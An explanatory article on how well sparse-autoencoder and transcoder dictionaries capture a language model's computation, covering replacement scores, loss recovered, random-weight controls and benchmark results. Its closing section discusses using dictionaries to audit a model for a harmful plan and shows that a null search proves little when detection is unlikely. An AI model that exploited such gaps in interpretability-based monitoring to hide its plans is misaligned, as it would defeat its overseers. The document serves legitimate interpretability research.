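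Error nodes can hide the part of a computation that matters most. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and misspellings, and the model refused. They could see latents related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered it. Little of the CLT's training data resembles this text, and the CLT probably predicts activations poorly there. Auditors looking for unusual behaviour would often work with unusual text, so average scores may overstate how much of the model the CLT captures in an audit.

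The exact match also holds only if nothing is perturbed. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the 18-layer model and its local replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew substantially from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. Adding the errors back prevents compounding on the original prompt, but new errors still compound after a perturbation.

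### The replacement and completeness scores

Both scores start from each node's inputs. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. These shares form a matrix $A$, in which the entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the shares that arrive over paths of two steps, and so on. The influence over paths of every length is

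$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Following connections backwards from the predicted token, every path ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node, because these have no inputs. The replacement score is the share of influence that ends at tokens:

$$R = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{\text{out},\,s} = 1 - \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{errors}} B_{\text{out},\,s}.$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. It is the share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by how much each one influences the prediction:

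$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - \epsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}.$$

Here $t$ runs over the nodes that have inputs, $I_t$ is node $t$'s influence on the prediction (1 for the predicted token itself), and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of that node's input that comes from error nodes.

In a chain where a prompt token activates one latent, that latent activates a second, and the second produces the answer, error nodes might supply 20 per cent of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness would then be 80 per cent, because 80 per cent of each node's input is explained. The replacement score would be $0.8^3$, or 51 per cent, because a path counts only if it reaches back to the prompt. With seven such steps, completeness would still be 80 per cent, but the replacement score would fall to 21 per cent.

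Anthropic's example graphs follow the same pattern. Both graphs below show how the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone".

| Dictionary, 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary transcoders, one per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT and ordinary transcoders are almost equal on completeness, so the CLT's advantage in replacement score probably comes from shorter paths. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. If each graph were a simple chain of that length, the scores would be $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to those in the table.

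A shorter path is easier to read, but it may leave out steps the original model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does this too, the CLT misrepresents it. A higher replacement score would then partly reflect a simplification.

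Neither score measures how the model computes its attention patterns, because the graph takes those patterns as given. Even a replacement score of 100 per cent would leave this out. For example, when a passage about visiting Aunt Sally breaks off at the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the main part of the computation.

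The scores also depend on how much of the graph researchers keep. A full graph is too large to read, so they usually prune it and count whatever they remove as error. For another of Anthropic's prompts, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 had 0.58. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, also scores the smaller graphs that users build by hand. In those graphs, only the latents a user has placed in a group count as explained, so the score depends on the user's selection as well as the dictionary.

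### Later multi-layer dictionaries

Better reconstruction does not always raise the replacement score. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared several designs on GPT-2 small using 260 prompts. CLTs generally did better than ordinary transcoders at the same sparsity, even with similar numbers of parameters. Adding a skip connection, a linear map from a transcoder's input to its output, reduced the reconstruction error but did not significantly improve the replacement score. The researchers suspect that skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers.

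Finetuning the transcoders on the model's predictions also reduced the KL divergence of the full replacement model without improving the replacement score, which surprised Lindsey and colleagues. One possible reason is that the transcoders learned to cancel one another's errors. That would help when they all run together, but it would not shrink the error nodes, which are calculated from the original model's activations.

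McDougall and colleagues released CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured FVU, which skip connections improved at a given L0, and the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N". CLTs needed fewer latents than ordinary transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number for both. Neither measure shows how well the model performs with every MLP replaced. The latent counts don't contradict the GPT-2 result, because a graph can concentrate its influence in fewer latents without reducing the share that comes from errors. They also come from a single prompt, which is weak evidence about the general case.

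*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are higher than the scores in Anthropic's example, even though the CLTs explained only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance, leaving more error than Anthropic's largest CLT for the 18-layer model. The models and prompts differ, so the scores cannot be used to rank the dictionaries. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. Reconstruction error therefore remains the usual training target, although it is only a proxy for the replacement score.

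*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) trains sparse replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLPs, which could help explain the part of the model that cross-layer transcoders leave out. Each replacement explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in its layer's output. These scores are for individual layers, so they don't show how errors compound when the replacements run together.

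*DifFRACT* (2026) runs the harder test on FLUX.1 [schnell], a text-to-image model. It replaces all 32 of the MLPs it studies with transcoders at once, without adding their errors back, and compares the finished images with the original model's on 512 prompts. The model refines each image in four passes, each starting from the result of the last, so errors can build up across passes as well as across layers.

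## How much of a model's computation do good scores show to be captured?

GPT-4 with a dictionary spliced in predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, but this doesn't mean that the dictionary captures a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The dictionary preserves about a third of what GPT-4 learned under one plausible set of assumptions, and nearly all of it under others. It may also explain much less than it preserves, because a dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations without showing how the model computed them.

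### The case for a large hidden gap

Much of the text a language model sees is easy to predict. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia models ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). Losses close to zero were by far the most common at every size, and larger models had more of them. Small models can also predict grammar, stock phrases and repeated names. On this view, a large model's advantage consists of many facts and skills that are each rarely needed, such as the syntax of an obscure programming language.

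A dictionary that kept the common patterns and lost most of the rare ones would therefore raise the average loss only slightly. In a stronger model, the same rise would also mean that more of the mechanisms had stopped working. If splicing left only a twentieth of each model's internal mechanisms working, GPT-2's predictions might change a great deal and GPT-4's much less, because a twentieth of GPT-4's mechanisms could be enough to predict most common tokens. This thought experiment explains why some researchers prefer the compute-equivalent to a raw rise in loss.

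### Skills learned in order of usefulness

To get from compute to a share of the computation, we need assumptions about what extra compute buys. Michaud and colleagues proposed a model that supplies them. It treats prediction as a list of separate skills, which they call quanta, and each skill is either learned or not. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The share of tokens that need skill number $k$ follows a power law:

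$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. In the simplest version each token needs exactly one skill. The loss on that token is $b$ if the model lacks the skill and $a$ if it has it. A model that has learned the $n$ most common skills then has an average loss of about

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

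The constant $a$ is the floor, and the rest is the reducible loss. To relate the loss to model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so $n$ is proportional to the parameter count.

They showed that this can happen on a task designed for the purpose. The task had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same argument to explain why the benefit of a bigger model depends on how much unique text is available.

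Under compute-optimal training, a model with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many parameters and, in Michaud and colleagues' account, would have about a third as many skills. If splicing removes only the rarest skills, the spliced model and the smaller model have the same third of the skills, which is why their losses match. So even under the assumptions that favour the inference, a tenth of the compute corresponds to about a third of the skills. This is an illustration, not an estimate for GPT-4.

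Suppose a model has learned a million skills and $\alpha$ is 0.34, the exponent Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for parameters. The distribution is then so skewed that only 0.36 per cent of tokens require any of the rarest 684,000 skills. Losing all of those skills would raise the model's reducible loss by 48 per cent, close to the 43 per cent that corresponded to a tenth of the compute in the earlier conversion.

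### Three kinds of damage with the same loss

Because the loss is an average, very different kinds of damage can raise it by the same amount. The table uses the same imaginary model with a million skills.

| What splicing does | Skills lost | Skills left |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the rarest skills | 684,000 | 32% |
| Removes only the 26th most common skill | 1 | 99.9999% |
| Cuts the benefit of every skill by 0.37 per cent | 0 | 100%, all slightly weaker |

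All three spliced models have nearly the same loss, and so nearly the same compute-equivalent. Removing the rarest skills loses the most skills for a given rise in loss, so under this model of skills, a dictionary with a compute-equivalent of 10 per cent must preserve at least a third of them.

Real dictionaries probably cause both slight blurring and the loss of rare skills. They are more likely to have latents for common concepts than for rare ones, which fits the loss of rare skills. But the error also contains distortion, some of which further training can correct. If half of the rise in the example came from slight blurring and half from lost rare skills, the spliced model would keep about 53 per cent of its skills.

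There are also reasons to doubt the model itself. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, as the simple version predicts, but for most it improved at several sizes. They infer that predicting most tokens draws on many skills at once, and they call these tokens polygenic. If so, losing a rare skill makes many predictions slightly worse, and we can't count lost skills by counting the tokens that need them.

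Skills may also build on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the hypothesis usually treats skills as contributing independently to the loss and leaves their dependencies largely unexplored. A model that can no longer recognise digits cannot add, even if its knowledge of addition is intact. Losing one common skill could then disable thousands of others, and the second row of the table would understate the damage.

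*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the scaling exponent for parameters but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The model also slightly underestimates the data exponent in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. With an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, it predicts $0.34/1.34 \approx 0.25$ for data, and the fitted value is 0.28. A later refit put both exponents at about 0.353, which raises the prediction to only 0.26 and makes the underestimate much larger.

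A more direct test would compare, token by token, a spliced model with the smaller model that matches its overall loss. If the dictionary drops rare skills, both models should fail on the same tokens. If it degrades everything a little, the spliced model should do slightly worse than the smaller one on easy tokens and better on tokens that need rare knowledge.

### What a spliced model still has

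The spliced model probably differs from a model trained on a tenth of the compute, because splicing changes the activations at one site and leaves every weight in place. The layers after the dictionary still hold the facts and procedures they learned in training, and can use them whenever the reconstruction contains enough to trigger them. A model trained on a tenth of the compute never learned many of these. The compute-equivalent may therefore understate what survives splicing.

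Benchmarks can check this because they test particular abilities instead of an average over text. Engels and colleagues mention an early attempt by Anders and Bloom (2024), who evaluated SAE reconstructions by a language model's performance on standard language-processing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report MMLU scores for three Gemma 2 models before and after splicing in a dictionary, without any adapters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The last column shows how much of the margin above guessing remained.

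| Model | Intact | With the dictionary | Margin over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 97% |

The spliced 9B model still scores 15 points higher than the intact 2B model, and the spliced 27B model scores slightly higher than the intact 9B model. Splicing in a dictionary seems to lower the 27B model's MMLU score less than shrinking the model to a third of its size would. This comparison is rough because the intact 9B and 27B models score only about two points apart. MMLU answers are also single letters, so a model can score well even if its ability to write or to reason over many steps is damaged.

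*Line of Sight* (2025) tested dictionaries for a model that takes both images and text. Measured against zero ablation, they recovered a share of the loss fairly competitive with that of dictionaries for text-only models. Splicing in reconstructions of the image tokens hardly reduced the model's accuracy on questions about pictures. But splicing in reconstructions at every token reduced accuracy to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent responses.

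One possible explanation is that the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text during a loss measurement, but continues from its own output when it answers a question, so one bad token can lead to more. The zero-ablation baseline probably also made the dictionaries look better than they were. Whatever the cause, a respectable loss recovered did not predict whether this model could still answer questions, and a researcher who wants to know that has to test the spliced model on questions.

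### Perfect scores that explain nothing

A dictionary that treats each entry of the activation vector as a latent reconstructs the activations exactly, because it is just the model's own neuron basis. Its FVU is zero, and its loss recovered and compute-equivalent are both 100 per cent. Yet it explains nothing, because it only lists the numbers that the researcher set out to understand. Reporting L0 as well rules out the neuron basis, but not the infinitely wide dictionary, which gets the same perfect scores with one active latent per token.

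Even a sparse dictionary with interpretable latents may describe only the results of a computation. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 23, and a dictionary at a late layer has a latent for "the answer is 391". That latent can reconstruct the activation perfectly and preserve the prediction without showing how the model multiplied the numbers. The earlier layers did the multiplication, and they ran with their original weights during the test. The GPT-4 dictionary sits five sixths of the way through the network, so most of GPT-4's layers have already run before the dictionary encodes anything. Its compute-equivalent measures how well the dictionary preserves one intermediate state.

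A dictionary's latents may also fail to match the features that produced the activations. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) trained four leading SAE designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

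A gap this large is possible even if the dictionary's only fault is missing rare features, because a small share of the features can account for most of the variance. The gap could also arise if latents mixed several features, since they would reconstruct well on average without matching any of those features. Explaining 71 per cent of the variance therefore does not mean that the dictionary has found 71 per cent of the features, or even close to that.

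### Controls with random weights

If a score measures how much of a model's learned computation a dictionary captures, it should drop sharply when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents on the residual stream of each trained model, of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and of the models before training.

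In many settings, the dictionaries for random models reconstructed activations about as well as those for trained models. Their latents were also about as easy to interpret, judged by whether a language model could use a description of a latent to pick out the tokens that activated it. The gap in interpretability was smaller for larger models than for the smallest. Results were much worse in a further control, which used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding (its input vector) with new random noise each time the token appeared.

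The difference between the controls suggests that good scores can come from sparse structure in the text itself. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and any one word is rare, so the network's activations keep some of that structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve this structure or even amplify it, but they leave the mechanism open. They also found that latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

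A low FVU can therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. Measures based on loss, such as loss recovered, do not have this flaw, because they at least depend on something that training produced. Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered makes sense only for a trained model, since a random one predicts very poorly with or without its original activations.

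More demanding tests can also distinguish dictionaries for trained models from those for untrained ones. Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare dictionaries for the trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B, and those for the trained model generally scored significantly higher. The exception was targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether switching off the latents for one class of text leaves classifiers for other classes unaffected. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of their metrics are meant for comparing dictionaries on the same model. For instance, classifiers on an untrained model start from a much lower accuracy, which could distort this comparison.

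Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the dictionary instead of the model. They trained dictionaries on real activations with either the latents' directions or their activity patterns fixed at random values. These dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting known concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). So dictionaries whose directions or activity patterns are partly arbitrary can score well even on some tests designed to measure more than reconstruction.

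### Fidelity and other measures of quality

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most earlier work judged progress by proxies whose practical relevance is unclear. Dictionaries with better reconstructions often do no better on the benchmark's other tests, which suggests that fidelity is not a good proxy for capturing a model's concepts. Several designs that aimed mainly at better reconstruction were hard to tell apart on the benchmark.

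The clearest counterexample is the Matryoshka SAE. It arranges latents in nested groups and requires each group to reconstruct the activation on its own, so a small set of general latents must do so without the more specific ones. In SAEBench's 2025 release, Matryoshka SAEs performed best on five of eight metrics for L0 values between 20 and 200, although Karvonen and colleagues describe their performance on one of the five, concept detection from a few latents, as "near best". They were slightly worse than other designs at balancing sparsity against fidelity. These differences were largest for dictionaries of 65,000 latents and may disappear in smaller ones.

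Feature absorption shows how a dictionary can score better while its latents get worse. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active whenever "short" appears. If the dictionary adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, it can leave the "starts with S" latent off. The reconstruction stays the same and L0 falls, but the "starts with S" latent now stays off for some words that start with S, for no obvious reason.

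*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained several designs on Gemma 2 2B following SAEBench's configurations, so their scores can be compared directly. All the dictionaries in the table were trained on 500 million tokens and have an L0 of about 80. Higher scores are better. The last column measures how well switching off latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier.

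| Design | Latents | Loss recovered | Absence of absorption | Removal of a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 16,384 | 98.7% | 0.907 | 0.354 |
| BatchTopK | 65,536 | 99.0% | 0.750 | 0.261 |
| Matryoshka | 16,384 | 98.5% | 0.993 | 0.459 |
| Matryoshka | 65,536 | 98.7% | 0.980 | 0.433 |

Widening the BatchTopK dictionary improved its loss recovered but noticeably lowered its scores on the other two tests. The dictionary with the highest loss recovered scored lowest on both, so choosing by loss recovered alone would mean picking the one whose latents are least reliable as labels for concepts. Karvonen and colleagues saw the same decline with width in every design they had tested before Matryoshka, whose scores generally held steady or improved.

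### Do dictionaries with similar scores agree?

If a high loss-recovered score meant that a dictionary had found the model's features, two dictionaries with similarly high scores should contain mostly the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues tested this while studying how much data an SAE needs. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80 recovered 97.9 per cent of the loss after 5 million tokens and 98.7 per cent after 500 million.

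These scores differ more than they appear to, because Ghosh and colleagues use the zero-ablation baseline. The smaller training run leaves 2.1 per cent of the loss unrecovered and the larger one leaves 1.3 per cent, so the smaller run's delta loss is about 60 per cent higher. After 50 million tokens, the score is 98.5 per cent and the delta loss is only about 15 per cent higher than the larger run's.

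Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this separately for the encoder, which determines when a latent is active, and the decoder, which determines what it contributes. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each.

| BatchTopK dictionaries, tokens | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B | Pythia-160M |
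|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% |

The shared percentages are reported without the width or L0 of the dictionaries, so they cannot be matched to particular loss scores. This matters little for Gemma, because the dictionaries trained on it had similar scores. Ghosh and colleagues trained four BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma, at two widths and with an L0 of about 80 or 160, and after 5 million tokens all four recovered between 97.9 and 98.7 per cent of the loss. The dictionary behind the 2.2 per cent figure therefore recovered at least 97.9 per cent of the loss while having almost no latents in common with the fully trained dictionary.

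The threshold is strict, and a looser test gives a more favourable result. For two thirds of the Gemma latents trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner. But a partner can be a poor match. In one pair of moderate similarity from the ReLU dictionaries, a latent for medical words, particularly about cancer and research, was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. ReLU dictionaries agreed more often overall, sharing 28 per cent of their latents after 5 million tokens and 47 per cent after 50 million.

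The two dictionaries may agree partly because their training runs began from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. Dictionaries with different starting weights would probably agree less. Paulo and Belrose, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that such dictionaries learn substantially different features from the same data.

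Two dictionaries can have low agreement without either being wrong. Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on a fixed fraction of the data leads to the same latents in the limit of unlimited data, but only if the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. If several sets of latents are equally good, more data will not determine which set training finds. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that recur across runs. Two dictionaries might therefore represent the same part of the activations with different latents.

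That supports the dictionaries as reconstructions more than it supports their latents as units of the model's computation. If a latent disappears when someone retrains the dictionary, a claim that the model uses the concept it represents needs other evidence, such as an experiment that switches the latent off.

### Why an incomplete dictionary can still be useful

Dictionaries can still be useful. Peng and colleagues defend them, while accepting that SAEs do badly when someone names a concept in advance. Across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE latents did not beat those that used the original activations. Partly because of such negative results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

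Peng and colleagues point instead to questions such as which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A researcher asking these questions doesn't know what to look for, and a dictionary provides a list of candidates, which can be useful even if it is incomplete. If a latent for surprise predicts clicks, the researcher can test that on new headlines, and the result doesn't depend on how many other concepts the dictionary lacks.

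A dictionary with a low compute-equivalent can fairly be defended in a similar way. Matching a spliced model to a smaller one shows how well the spliced model would replace the original on all kinds of text. Someone who wants to explain one narrow behaviour, or to monitor a model for one kind of output, needs the dictionary to capture only what matters for that purpose, and they can often test that directly.

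Both defences cover only claims that something is present. A latent that someone has found can be checked by looking at what activates it and by switching it off. If a search finds nothing, there is nothing to check, and how much the search shows depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model represents some harmful plan, and that a search of the dictionary would reveal such a plan with probability $d$. Assume also that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining probability is

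$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 10 per cent and $d$ is 60 per cent, the probability falls to 4.3 per cent. If $d$ is 99 per cent, it falls to 0.1 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is roughly the share of London boroughs that had a latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, but London boroughs are fairly common in text. If the plan is rare enough that $d$ is 5 per cent, the probability falls only to 9.5 per cent, and the auditor has learned almost nothing. Loss recovered could be 99 per cent in all three cases.
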